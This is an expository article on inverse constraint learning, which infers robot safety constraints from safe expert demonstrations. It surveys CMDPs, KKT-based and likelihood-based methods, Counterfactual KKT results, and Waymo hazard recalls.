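# Learning safety constraints from demonstrations when the hazards are not known in advance

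## What a safe demonstration shows and what it leaves out

In robotics and machine learning, inverse constraint learning is the problem of inferring safety constraints from demonstrations. The learner, usually a robot or its software, receives recordings of an expert doing a task without coming to harm. It must work out which situations the expert was avoiding, without being given a list of the dangers. Researchers call it inverse constrained reinforcement learning when the inference relies on reinforcement learning, which trains software by reward.

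When two cars approach a crosswalk in neighbouring lanes, the front car can block the rear car's view of a pedestrian who is about to step out. *People as Sensors* (Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2017) treated the front car's slowing as a sensor reading that could reveal the pedestrian. Five people drove in a simulator for about an hour each, making 1,440 approaches in all, and a pedestrian appeared in half of them. The researchers used part of these recordings to estimate how probable each pattern of speed and braking is when a given patch of road is occupied and when it is empty. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that somebody is standing in a patch the rear car cannot see, which rises when the front car brakes. The resulting maps were closer to the true scene than those from a standard mapping method.

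The inference is incomplete because different situations can produce the same behavior. The follow-up *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (2021) notes that a driver may brake for one pedestrian or for a group, and that a driver who holds a steady speed may have an open road ahead or a line of moving traffic. A detour is similarly ambiguous. If someone in a hurry to get home drives around a street, that street probably contained something worth avoiding. The detour doesn't show what it was, how far it extends, or whether the next street over is any better, since the driver had no reason to go there.

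### States, policies and cost limits

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, which describes decisions one step at a time. A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as a car's position and speed. An *action* is what the agent does in a state, such as braking. The *dynamics* give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, and a demonstration is a trajectory recorded from an expert. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The *reward* is a number for each state and action that measures progress on the task, and the *return* is the sum of rewards along a trajectory.

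A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second number, the cost, and a limit on it. The agent looks for the policy π that will

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ε

Here r is the reward, c the cost and ε the limit. E is the average over chance events, and γ, a number just below 1, gives later steps less weight. A problem with several constraints has several costs, each with its own limit. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two cases. If costs are never negative and ε is zero, the constraint is hard, and the agent must never incur a cost. If ε is above zero, the constraint is soft, and the agent may sometimes enter a costly state as long as the average cost stays within the limit.

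Ordinary planning finds π from r, c and ε, whereas inverse constraint learning infers c from demonstrations. Most methods also assume that the learner knows the nominal reward, meaning the task reward that the expert pursues, apart from the unknown constraint. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a generic car model with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². Recordings of one particular car on one particular road might never exceed 100 km/h or 4 m/s². A speed limit explains the first gap and a weak engine the second. Both count as constraints, and the learner cannot tell from the recordings alone whether a constraint is a rule or a physical limit of the car.

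### Why people learn constraints instead of writing them down

Some constraints, such as a maximum torque for a robot's joint, are easy to write down, but others are not. You would not think to tell a friend making toast in your kitchen not to break the plates. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to illustrate that such rules are hard to express mathematically, and also easy to forget because any human helper already knows them. Some constraints also change with circumstances. In an example from Liu and colleagues' survey, the safe gap between cars merging on a highway shrinks in slow, dense traffic and grows in bad weather.

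The recent record of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, shows how long the list of hazards can get. These hazards came to light one at a time, after the cars were on the road. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that in June 2026 the company recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles whose software had repeatedly failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that by the end of November Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over closed freeway lanes and over cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* (Hawkins, 2026) adds incidents involving school buses with their stop lights flashing, train tracks and a flooded street in San Antonio.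 Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, and the incidents do not settle whether learned rules would have done better than written ones.

### A constraint is not a large penalty

Subtracting points for danger is simpler than learning a constraint, but it can lead to different behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning, the older and better-known technique, infers a reward from behaviour, and that reward can include such a penalty. Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two routes. The short route earns 10, the long one earns 9, and the expert always takes the long one. A learner may conclude that the short route is off limits, or that it carries a penalty of, say, 1.5, which lowers its value to 8.5. Either conclusion reproduces the expert's choice. If the long route then gets worse and earns only 8, the learner with the constraint still takes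 it, but the learner with the penalty switches to the short route because 8.5 is more than 8.

One could make the penalty enormous, but the demonstration gives no reason to, since any penalty above 1 explains it. With a soft constraint, there may be no penalty that works. Suppose a courier may use a risky shortcut on at most one trip in ten. The best policy is to take it at random on a tenth of the trips. If the penalty is smaller than the value of the time saved, the courier should always take the shortcut, and if it is larger, the courier should never take it. If the two are equal, every policy is optimal, including always taking the shortcut. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves the general result that in some CMDPs, every reward that inverse reinforcement learning could return has unsafe optimal policies. It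 also proves that when two tasks share a constraint, there may be no single penalty that explains both experts.

This problem is not limited to random policies. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. The solution is x = arcsin ε. If a penalty replaces the limit, so that the quantity to minimise is cos x + c sin x, no value of c gives that solution. When c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit, and when c is above 1, it is at 0, which is needlessly cautious. They also argue that penalties weaken accountability, because raising a stated limit visibly relaxes the requirement, while lowering a coefficient passes for routine tuning. They grant that a penalty may be the better tool for soft preferences.

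Penalties can sometimes replace constraints. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is equivalent to an unconstrained problem with an adjusted reward. But that reward is not guaranteed to work under different dynamics or constraints, and people usually learn from demonstrations in order to apply the result in new settings.

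### Crashed, bound to crash, and still safe

A "dangerous state" can mean one in which the harm has already happened or one from which it can no longer be avoided. Control theory distinguishes the two. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) illustrate the distinction in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* with a car driving through a forest. The *failure set* contains the states in which the car has hit a tree. The *backward reachable tube* contains those states and every state from which the car can no longer avoid hitting one. The *safe set* contains all other states. From each of them, some way of driving keeps the car out of the failure set indefinitely, even under the worst-case wind and friction. *CN-CBF* (2026) uses the same division for robots moving among moving obstacles.

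Suppose the car can brake at 5 m/s² and has no room to steer. At 20 m/s it needs 40 metres to stop, so a car 30 metres from the tree is already in the tube, because it has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time. At 10 m/s it needs only 10 metres, and the same spot is safe. With brakes twice as strong, the faster car can stop in 20 metres, so it is outside the tube too. The tube therefore depends on the vehicle, while the failure set does not. This matters because Qadri and colleagues prove, for an idealised case, that a learner recovers the tube from safe demonstrations rather than the failure set.

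(For methods that judge whole policies instead of single states, "safe set" means the policies that satisfy the constraints.)

### Not knowing where and not knowing what

People speak of "unknown hazards" in two senses, and much of what a demonstration can teach depends on which sense applies.

A hazard of unknown location is one that the learner can represent but cannot yet locate. The pedestrian behind the car is an example, because the rear car's map is made of cells and the car only has to determine whether each one is occupied or empty. Scobee and Sastry tested their method on a similar case. They recorded people walking through an empty space, learned a reward from those walks, and then inferred a new obstacle from the way later walkers went around it. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, explicitly assume that the learner can represent the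 hazard. Their learner knows in advance the feature function that maps a trajectory into the space where the constraint is defined, and has to find the unsafe region in that space.

A hazard of unknown kind depends on something that the learner's features do not represent. The standard example comes from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). An engineer trains a robot to recognise the lawns and dirt paths it was built for, but the robot then encounters lava. Its terrain classifier has no category for lava and produces a meaningless output, so the reward computed from that output is arbitrary and the robot may drive into the lava. The engineer in this example wrote a reward and gave no demonstrations, but a learner that had watched a hundred safe trips over grass and dirt would be no better prepared for lava.

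A demonstration can still contain evidence of a hazard that was not known in advance, but the learner can infer the wrong rule from it. Suppose a driver goes around a flooded street, and the learner records only positions and speeds. It can conclude that this stretch of road is off limits. It will then avoid the street on dry days too, and drive into the next flooded one. If its features had included water depth, it could have learned the right rule. Even with that feature, the system needs a rule against driving into deep water. According to Waymo, as reported by Hawkins, the San Antonio taxi detected the water and registered that it might be too deep, but slowed down and kept going.

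### One walk, sixteen maps

Safe demonstrations do not fully determine what is dangerous, even when the learner has all the right features. For example, a walker on a three-by-three grid wants to get from the middle of the left column to the middle of the right column in as few steps as possible, without moving diagonally. Going straight through the centre takes two steps, but the walker goes up, along the top row and down again, which takes four. This path covers five squares and misses the centre and the whole bottom row. Each of those four squares may be safe or dangerous, so sixteen maps of the danger are consistent with the demonstration.

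If we know that the reward favours short routes, we can rule out the eight maps that mark the centre safe, because the walker would have crossed it. The other eight remain possible, because the bottom route also takes four steps and the walker would have lost nothing by avoiding it even if it were safe. These maps range from one where only the centre is dangerous to one where every unvisited square is. Repeating the walk does not distinguish between them unless we assume that the walker picks at random between equally good routes. In that case, a long run of walks along the top starts to suggest that the bottom route is dangerous.

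Kim and colleagues note that if two constraints differ only on states the expert never visits, it is unclear how to choose between them. Liu and colleagues call the problem ill-posed, and describe a ban on every state missing from the demonstrations as a trivial solution. The problem is harder when the learner does not know the expert's reward. Lindner and colleagues prove that, for any policy that is not a mixture of the demonstrated ones, some rewards and costs make every demonstration optimal and that policy unsafe, so the demonstrations alone can never show that it is safe. More varied demonstrations narrow the choice of constraint for only some hazards.

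Both extremes cause problems when the walker's apprentice has to fetch something from the bottom right corner. If it has banned every unvisited square, it cannot do the job, but if it has banned only the centre, it sets off across three squares that nobody has tested. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, describe their aim as balancing conservatism against high-reward trajectories with potentially unsafe steps.

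### Four answers

The literature offers four answers to the question of what may be concluded about a place like the bottom row.

One approach is to infer what is forbidden from the rewards the expert passed up. In Chou and colleagues' version, any higher-reward trajectory that the expert could have taken must break some unknown constraint. This rules out the centre square but leaves the bottom row undecided. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) simulates higher-reward alternatives close to the demonstrations and uses them in place of the unsafe examples that safe data lack.

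Lindner and colleagues allow a new policy only if it amounts to a mixture of policies that experts have demonstrated and that are known to be safe. This rules out the bottom row. Kim and colleagues object that a learner that can only repeat old behaviour may do very badly on a new task.

Others require evidence of failures and near-misses, so they leave the bottom row undecided until someone slips there or a supervisor pulls the robot back. Liu and colleagues point to a growing body of work on learning from such interventions, which also suits systems that people cannot operate well enough to give demonstrations.

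The remaining answer is to keep the uncertainty and ask for help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a robot unsure of its true reward can plan cautiously or ask a person. The method in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) looks for features that vary widely across demonstrations, on the reasoning that demonstrators hold steady the features they are attending to. The robot then names the doubtful features in ordinary language and requests demonstrations that address them. This works for features the robot already has, but the lawn robot had no feature for lava.

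## Inferring prohibitions from cheaper paths the expert did not take

Suppose the expert acts optimally, and the learner knows the expert's objective and which trajectories were physically possible. Any possible trajectory that would have met the objective better than the expert's must then violate a constraint. The learner can use each such trajectory as an unsafe example without anyone having to carry it out.

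Most of this work comes from control theory, where the expert minimises a task cost, such as distance or time, instead of maximising a reward. The task cost is the negative of the nominal reward and is separate from the safety cost in a CMDP. A "cheaper" trajectory is one the expert would have preferred.

### From cheaper trajectories to a map

The 2018 method of Chou and colleagues assumes that the task cost, the dynamics, the control limits, and the start and goal of each demonstration are known. It needs the task cost because it would otherwise be unclear whether the expert swerved to avoid something or to reduce that cost.

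The method first generates trajectories cheaper than the expert's. A real robot has infinitely many, so the method samples them at random with a technique called hit-and-run, which treats each whole trajectory as a single point in a high-dimensional space. Starting from a point in the set of cheaper, physically possible trajectories, hit-and-run picks a random direction, moves a random distance without leaving the set, and repeats. After enough moves, the sample covers the set evenly.

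A long cheaper trajectory is weak evidence, because it shows only that at least one of its states is forbidden. The method therefore also samples short pieces, keeping most of a demonstration fixed and changing a few points. If a cheaper trajectory differs from one known to be safe at only a single point, that point must be forbidden. This works when the task cost is a sum over steps, because replacing a piece with a cheaper one then always lowers the cost of the whole trajectory.

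The learner then divides the space into cells and gives each cell z a variable O(z), which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is safe. An integer program, meaning a search over whole-number values, looks for an assignment that satisfies two conditions:

Σ O(z) = 0 over the cells of each demonstration

Σ O(z) ≥ 1 over the cells of each cheaper trajectory

On the three-by-three grid, the first condition sets the five squares the walker visited to 0, and the second sets the centre to 1. Neither condition determines the values in the bottom row.

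Many assignments usually satisfy both conditions, so picking one would be a guess. Instead, the method takes each undecided cell in turn, assumes it is safe, and checks whether the program still has a solution. If there is none, every map consistent with the evidence forbids that cell, and the method adds it to a list of forbidden cells. In the walker example, the program has no solution if the centre square is assumed safe, but several if the bottom left square is. Under the method's assumptions, every cell on the list is forbidden, but cells missing from it may be forbidden too, so it is risky for a planner to treat them all as safe.

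### From 33 million maps to three

Chou and colleagues use a five-by-five grid to show how much information is added by the shorter trajectories that the expert did not take. A robot moves between neighbouring squares, including diagonally, and minimises the distance it travels. The forbidden squares form a U. At the start, each of the 25 squares may be safe or forbidden, so there are 2²⁵ (about 33.6 million) possible maps. The grid is small enough to list every shorter trajectory instead of sampling them.

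| Demonstrations seen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps left, using visited squares only | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Maps left, adding cheaper trajectories | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

The figure of 256 is 2⁸, so the four demonstrations leave eight squares unvisited. The cheaper trajectories show that six of these are forbidden. The last three maps differ only in the other two squares, at least one of which is forbidden. No further demonstration can distinguish these maps, because no task has a cheaper trajectory that passes through just one of the two squares. Chou and colleagues also prove, more generally, that a learner can identify only an outer layer of an obstacle in this way.

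The cells can also be ranges of a feature, such as slope, instead of places. In another test, a robot crosses hilly ground and slips wherever the slope reaches 0.05. The learner divided the range of slopes into steps of 0.005 and recovered the limit exactly from one demonstration. Like a rule about water depth, a rule about slope carries over to new places, but the learner could find it only because somebody had supplied slope as a feature.

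### Shapes instead of cells

Grids become unmanageable as dimensions are added. Ten divisions in each of six dimensions make a million cells, and a grid-based method learns nothing about a cell that no trajectory has crossed. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) replaces the cells with a shape that has a few unknown parameters, such as a box whose sides the learner must locate. A point is certainly forbidden if it lies inside every box that fits the evidence, certainly safe if it lies outside all of them, and otherwise uncertain. Because the shape links neighbouring points, the learner can draw conclusions about places that no trajectory has touched. The method also works with a simulator in place of written-out equations for the dynamics.

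In one experiment, a seven-joint robot arm had to carry a cup without tilting it too far or bringing it too close to a person. The learner had to find upper and lower limits on three angles and three coordinates. It misclassified no points after learning from seven computer-generated optimal demonstrations. In another experiment, the learner recovered the limits on how fast a drone may rotate from two demonstrations.

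The assumed shape can also be wrong. Chou and colleagues prove that the guarantee fails if the forbidden region needs more boxes than the learner uses. When they tested the method on a U-shaped obstacle, the learner at first fitted two boxes and marked some safe ground as forbidden. The third demonstration forced it to add a third box, which removed the error. No amount of data can establish that there are enough boxes, because an obstacle may have parts that no demonstration has come near. Assuming far more boxes than anyone expects to need restores the guarantee, but leaves more points that the learner can't classify as safe or forbidden.

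### How a demonstration reveals a limit

Sampling lower-cost trajectories is hard when the dynamics are complicated. In *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) avoid sampling by applying the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions to the demonstration itself. These conditions hold at the optimum of any smooth, well-behaved constrained problem.

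A driver who would like to travel at 60 km/h shows how this works. Let the task cost be (v − 60)², where v is the speed, and suppose that the driver does 50. At that speed the cost is still falling by 20 for each extra km/h, so the driver would gain by speeding up a little. An optimal driver would stay at 50 only if something ruled out going faster. If the unknown rule has the form v ≤ θ, the KKT conditions are

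v ≤ θ

λ ≥ 0

λ(v − θ) = 0

2(v − 60) + λ = 0

The Lagrange multiplier λ measures how much the driver would gain from a slightly higher limit. Under the fourth condition, the slope of the cost and the effect of the limit must cancel out, so λ = 20 at v = 50. Under the third condition, λ can differ from zero only when the driver is exactly at the limit, so θ must be 50. A driver who does 60 has λ = 0, and then any limit of 60 or more fits. A demonstration therefore reveals an active constraint and its position when the multiplier is nonzero, but otherwise shows only that the observed behaviour was allowed.

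For a robot, the conditions cover a whole trajectory, with multipliers for every time step and for the known constraints as well. The learner searches for constraint parameters and multipliers that satisfy the conditions for all demonstrations at once. Chou and colleagues did this for a robot bartender with 15 unknown parameters, which described the edges of the furniture, the angles at which a drink spills, and the space around a customer that the arm should avoid. They computed an estimate in 17.2 seconds from five demonstrations by a person in virtual reality.

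Nearly all the information about a constraint comes from states where it is active, so it makes sense to ask for demonstrations that contain such states. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) chooses the start and goal of each new demonstration so that the best path is likely to touch the constraint's boundary where the learner is least sure of it. This method recovered constraints more accurately than choosing starts and goals at random.

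The KKT conditions also require less of the expert, since they hold for any local optimum, meaning a trajectory that no small change would improve. Suppose a driver goes around the north side of a lake without realising that the south side is shorter. The 2018 method would wrongly infer that something on the south side is forbidden. The KKT method would avoid this error because no small change to the northern route makes it better.

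The learner can conclude less if it assumes only local optimality. In one of Chou and colleagues' examples, two trajectories bend around a box. If both are globally optimal, a solid area must be forbidden, but if they are only locally optimal, an obstacle as thin as a line would explain both bends, so the learner cannot conclude that any area is forbidden. Chou and colleagues prove that a learner with every cheaper trajectory can never infer more from local optimality than from global optimality. In practice the learner has only a sample of those trajectories, and in their drone experiment it learned more with the KKT method than with sampling.

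### Several agents at once

When two robots swerve to avoid each other, the constraint is on the distance between them, which a map of forbidden places cannot express. Zhang, Chiu and Chou (2025) extend the KKT method to such cases in *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions*. They assume that the demonstrations are local Nash equilibria, in which no agent could do better by slightly changing its own trajectory while the others keep to theirs. Each agent then has its own KKT conditions, and the learner looks for a constraint under which all these conditions hold. Learning round keep-out zones took 0.03 seconds with two agents and 6.24 seconds with a hundred. The single-agent method failed to recover the constraints accurately from the same kind of data.

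Some constraints provably cannot be recovered from demonstrations. If the other constraints always keep the agents well away from a limit, that limit has no effect on their behaviour, and other values fit the demonstrations just as well. For example, if a vehicle can only reach 60 km/h, its demonstrations cannot distinguish a speed limit of 100 km/h from one of 90.

This ambiguity matters once a robot acts on what it has learned. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a plan based on a single constraint that fitted the demonstrations violated the real constraint, while a plan that respected every constraint consistent with the demonstrations stayed safe.

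### Counterfactual KKT

All these methods need equations for the dynamics or a simulator, and most also need a known shape. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues introduced Counterfactual KKT, which needs neither and learns from safe demonstrations alone.

The method first trains a neural network on the demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action. It then takes a 24-step stretch of a demonstration, adds random noise to the expert's actions, and uses the network to predict where the altered actions would lead. It does this 64 times for each stretch. These simulated trajectories, called rollouts, are never run on the real system.

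Each rollout's score is its total reward plus an estimate of the reward still obtainable from its last state. Without that estimate, a rollout that ended with the robot lunging forward and about to fall would score well. The method scores the expert's actions the same way, using the same network, and keeps only the altered rollouts that score higher than the expert's.

A second neural network represents the constraint by giving each state and action a number, where anything above zero is forbidden. Training lowers these numbers on the demonstrations and raises them on the rollouts that beat the expert. It also penalises departures from an approximate version of the KKT conditions, applied one step at a time because the exact version made training unstable.

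A short lemma justifies treating any rollout that scores higher than the expert as unsafe. Suppose such a rollout breaks no constraint during its 24 steps. If no safe continuation exists from its last state, the lemma sets that state's value to minus infinity, so the rollout could not have scored higher. If a safe continuation exists, joining the best one to the rollout gives a complete, safe trajectory that is better than the expert's, which is impossible because the expert was optimal. The rollout must therefore break a constraint during those 24 steps.

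The proof requires a globally optimal expert, exact dynamics and exact values for the last states. Zhang and colleagues do not expect these conditions to hold exactly, so they measured how often the conclusion was true anyway. In five simulated control tasks, between 92% and 100% of the selected rollouts contained at least one forbidden state. The share of individual states that were forbidden ranged from 75% to 100%, so in the worst task about a quarter of the states the method used as examples of danger were safe. This second figure matters because the lemma guarantees only one violation per rollout, while the training raises the average over the whole rollout.

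Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on four simulated mazes with hidden obstacles. They measured the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions: the area that both maps forbid divided by the area that at least one forbids. Counterfactual KKT averaged 0.707. The main baseline, ICSDICE, averaged 0.425, even though it also had data from policies that may have broken the constraint. To make the methods comparable, the researchers marked as forbidden the 15% of positions that each method rated most dangerous, so the comparison tests how well a method ranks positions, not whether it can place the boundary correctly unaided.

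The five control tasks use simulated robots with 11 to 27 state variables. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 1,000, on which the robot broke the hidden constraint.

| Task and what the constraint limits | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant_ls: forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 96.8% |
| BlockedHopper: angle of the foot | 110.6 | 17.6 | 84.1% |
| BlockedAnt: speed of the joints | 82.3 | 15.3 | 81.4% |
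| Walker_ls: forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 56.3% |
| HalfCheetah: position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 34.6% |

These are large improvements, but a robot that breaks its constraint in 54 or 74 steps out of 1,000 is not safe. The results for those two tasks also varied widely between training runs. Zhang and colleagues learned the constraint from safe data alone, but they trained the robots' final policies on a mixed dataset that included violations. Following the procedure used for ICSDICE, they first removed the transitions that the constraint forbade.

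Training with parts of the method removed helps to explain why it works. On Ant_ls, the true constraint allows 77% of the transitions in the mixed dataset. A constraint trained only on the better rollouts allowed none, one trained only on the KKT conditions allowed 99%, and one trained on both allowed 68%. Most other tasks showed a similar pattern. The rollouts were good for ranking states by danger but could not determine the threshold between allowed and prohibited states, which the KKT conditions at the demonstrations helped to set.

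### Experts who could have done better

People take detours out of habit, and a learner that treats their paths as optimal will infer a false prohibition from each detour. The simplest remedy is to allow a margin for suboptimal paths. If a person's walk is assumed to be at most 10% longer than the shortest permitted one, a 110-metre walk implies a prohibition only on alternatives shorter than 100 metres. Chou and colleagues describe this option in their 2018 paper and note that a large margin leaves little to learn from.

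For demonstrations by people steering a car in a driving simulator, they used probabilities instead. They treated a trajectory as certainly unsafe if its cost was below 90% of the demonstration's, and the probability fell steadily to zero as the cost rose from 90% to 100%. The resulting map had the largest error of all their experiments. As another remedy, the 2019 method looks for the constraint that explains as many of the lower-cost trajectories as possible and ignores the rest.

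The KKT methods can tolerate small departures from the KKT conditions, but they then lose their guarantee. Chou and colleagues explain that there is no general way to calculate how far a given amount of inefficiency violates the conditions. In practice, their estimates usually still erred toward claiming too little.

In a separate experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the learner knew the form of the constraint and had to estimate one number from a single demonstration, using learned dynamics. Both HalfCheetah and BlockedAnt had to stay above position −3.0. The learner estimated the limit at −2.98 for HalfCheetah and −2.05 for BlockedAnt. Zhang and colleagues link the larger error to the BlockedAnt demonstration, which fitted the KKT conditions less well. The error was conservative, ruling out nearly one unit of safe positions. ICSDICE was wrong by about as much in the other direction, and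 its limit of −3.99 would have let the robot enter the forbidden region.

### The wrong task cost

A walker who prefers shade may take a longer, shaded street on a hot day. A learning algorithm that models the walker as minimizing only distance will infer that the shorter, sunny street is forbidden, and more demonstrations from hot days will reinforce the error.

A learner that is unsure of the task cost can allow for several possibilities. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) points out that only one part of the mathematics has to change, the condition that balances the slopes. Chou and colleagues tested two sets of possible task costs and found that the effect on what the learner can conclude may be large or small.

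The first set had two unknown coefficients, but they could be negative, which allowed for an expert who wanted the longest path. Such an expert might take a curved route even with no obstacle present, so the learner could not classify any point as safe or forbidden. The second set had twenty unknown coefficients, all positive, so every candidate expert disliked long paths, and the learner recovered the obstacle exactly. The result therefore depends more on whether some plausible motive would explain the behaviour without any constraint than on how many coefficients are unknown.

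One could also learn the task cost first. *DEMONSTRATE* (Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system that turns commands in ordinary language into robot movements, describes estimating cost and constraint together as difficult and often ambiguous. The system instead learns the cost from one set of demonstrations, in which the unsafe region does not affect the best path, and then learns the constraint from a second set, in which it does. This is sensible when the demonstrator knows where the danger is, but if nobody does, it is hard to tell which demonstrations belong in the first set.

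Even a task cost that is nearly right can mislead the learner, because the KKT conditions depend on the cost's slope. Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward in Counterfactual KKT with a neural network trained to predict it. On HalfCheetah, violations rose from 54.3 to 133.5 steps per 1,000. Training the network to match the reward's slope as well reduced them to 51.1. On BlockedAnt, the same correction still left 67.0 violations, compared with 15.3 with the true reward. The correction also requires the true reward's slope, which is unavailable to a learner that does not know the reward.

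### Alternatives that may not exist

The inference fails if the cheaper path was physically impossible. A network trained only on safe driving may wrongly predict that a car can take a bend at twice the usual speed, and the learner will then attribute the expert's slower speed to a prohibition instead of to physics.

Counterfactual KKT is vulnerable to this problem because its rollouts are meant to go where the expert did not, but it learns its dynamics only from the demonstrations. In the control tasks, actions range from −1 to 1 and the noise had a standard deviation of 2, so more than half of the altered actions ended up at one extreme or the other. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the rollouts depends on the learned dynamics away from the demonstrations. Doubling the rollouts to 48 steps raised the average number of violations in all five tasks, as one would expect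 if prediction errors build up, but the differences were mostly small compared with the variation between runs.

Their check on the selected rollouts only partly resolves the worry. They applied the true constraint to the states that the network predicted, which shows that most of those states were forbidden, but not that the real robot would have reached them. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a small error in the learned dynamics shifts the estimated constraint by a correspondingly small amount, but the proof covers constraints of known form and holds only close to the fitted model.

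Knowing the dynamics does not remove the difficulty entirely, because a computer checks a trajectory only at separate moments. In one of the 2018 experiments, some cheaper trajectories crossed both the real obstacle and open ground that no demonstration had visited. If none of the checked moments falls inside the obstacle, the program still has to mark a cell on the trajectory as forbidden, so it picks one in the open ground. Chou and colleagues found a cluster of such false prohibitions beside the obstacle. The learner treats those cells as certainly forbidden until a later demonstration crosses the open ground.

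## Inferring prohibitions by likelihood and by adversarial training

A statistical approach allows for experts who are only roughly optimal by assuming that they take better trajectories more often than worse ones. The learner then looks for the constraint that makes the recorded trajectories most probable.

### How a prohibition makes a demonstration more probable

Scobee and Sastry take their model of the expert from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard way to learn rewards from imperfect behaviour. If actions have predictable results, the probability that the expert follows trajectory ξ under a constraint C is

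P(ξ | C) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Z(C) if ξ obeys C, and 0 otherwise

Here R(ξ) is the total reward of ξ, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(β R) over every trajectory that obeys C, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. β describes how reliably the expert optimises. When β is zero, the expert acts at random, and as β grows, the expert takes the best permitted trajectory almost every time. Scobee and Sastry absorb β into the reward, so it does not appear below.

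For N independent demonstrations that all obey C, the probabilities multiply:

P(ξ₁, …, ξ_N | C) = exp(R(ξ₁) + … + R(ξ_N)) / Z(C)ᴺ

The constraint does not affect the numerator, so the learner can raise this probability only by reducing Z(C). The best constraint therefore removes as much probability as possible from the unconstrained model without ruling out any demonstration. If all constraints were equally plausible beforehand, this is also the most probable constraint given the demonstrations, by Bayes' rule.

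Suppose a driver can reach town by a bridge, a river road or a hill road, with total rewards of −2, −4 and −6, and always takes the river road. The model gives these probabilities:

| Forbidden | Bridge | River road | Hill road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Bridge | 0 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Bridge and hill road | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Forbidding the bridge explains most of the driver's behaviour, but forbidding the hill road as well explains it perfectly. The learner therefore forbids the hill road too, although its only fault is that it is slow. Under Chou and colleagues' rule, the learner would conclude nothing about the hill road, because it is worse than the road the driver took.

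The evidence against the hill road is weak at first. Suppose we know that the bridge is off limits and think the hill road has an even chance of being off limits too. One trip along the river road raises that chance to only 53%, ten trips raise it to 78%, and fifty raise it to 99.8%. A maximum-likelihood rule doesn't account for these differences and bans the hill road after a single trip.

Even fifty trips are convincing evidence of a ban only if the model of the driver is right. The calculation assumes that the driver would take the hill road 12% of the time if it were allowed. A driver who always takes the best permitted road would produce the same fifty recordings even if the hill road were safe. The model can approximate such a driver with a larger β. At β = 3, the hill road's share falls to about 0.25%, so banning it barely changes the likelihood of the recordings.

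### Stopping before everything is forbidden

The same thing happens on a whole map. If the learner may forbid any combination of states and actions, the likelihood is highest when it forbids everything that is missing from the demonstrations. A designer can prevent this by limiting the learner to a library of plausible constraints, or by penalising large ones. Scobee and Sastry instead add small constraints one at a time and stop early. Each small constraint forbids a single state, action or feature, and each round has three steps:

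1. For every candidate that no demonstration violates, the algorithm computes the share of trajectories that would violate it, given the constraints found so far.
2. It selects the candidate with the largest share.
3. It calculates how much the new constraint would reduce the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the mismatch between the observed trajectories and the predicted ones. If the reduction exceeds a threshold, the algorithm adds the constraint and starts another round. Otherwise it stops.

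Finding the best combination of constraints is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for large problems. After two rounds, the greedy version has removed at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair of constraints, and this figure never falls below 63% in later rounds.

For the driver, the KL divergence is 2.14 with nothing forbidden, 0.127 with the bridge forbidden, and zero with the hill road forbidden too. Scobee and Sastry used a threshold of 0.1 in their experiments, so their algorithm would ban the hill road. If the hill road had a reward of −7 instead of −6, banning it would reduce the divergence by only 0.049, so the algorithm would not ban it. The algorithm is therefore most likely to ban harmless alternatives when they are nearly as good as the expert's choice. The number of trips makes no difference, because the divergence depends only on the proportions of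 different trajectories.

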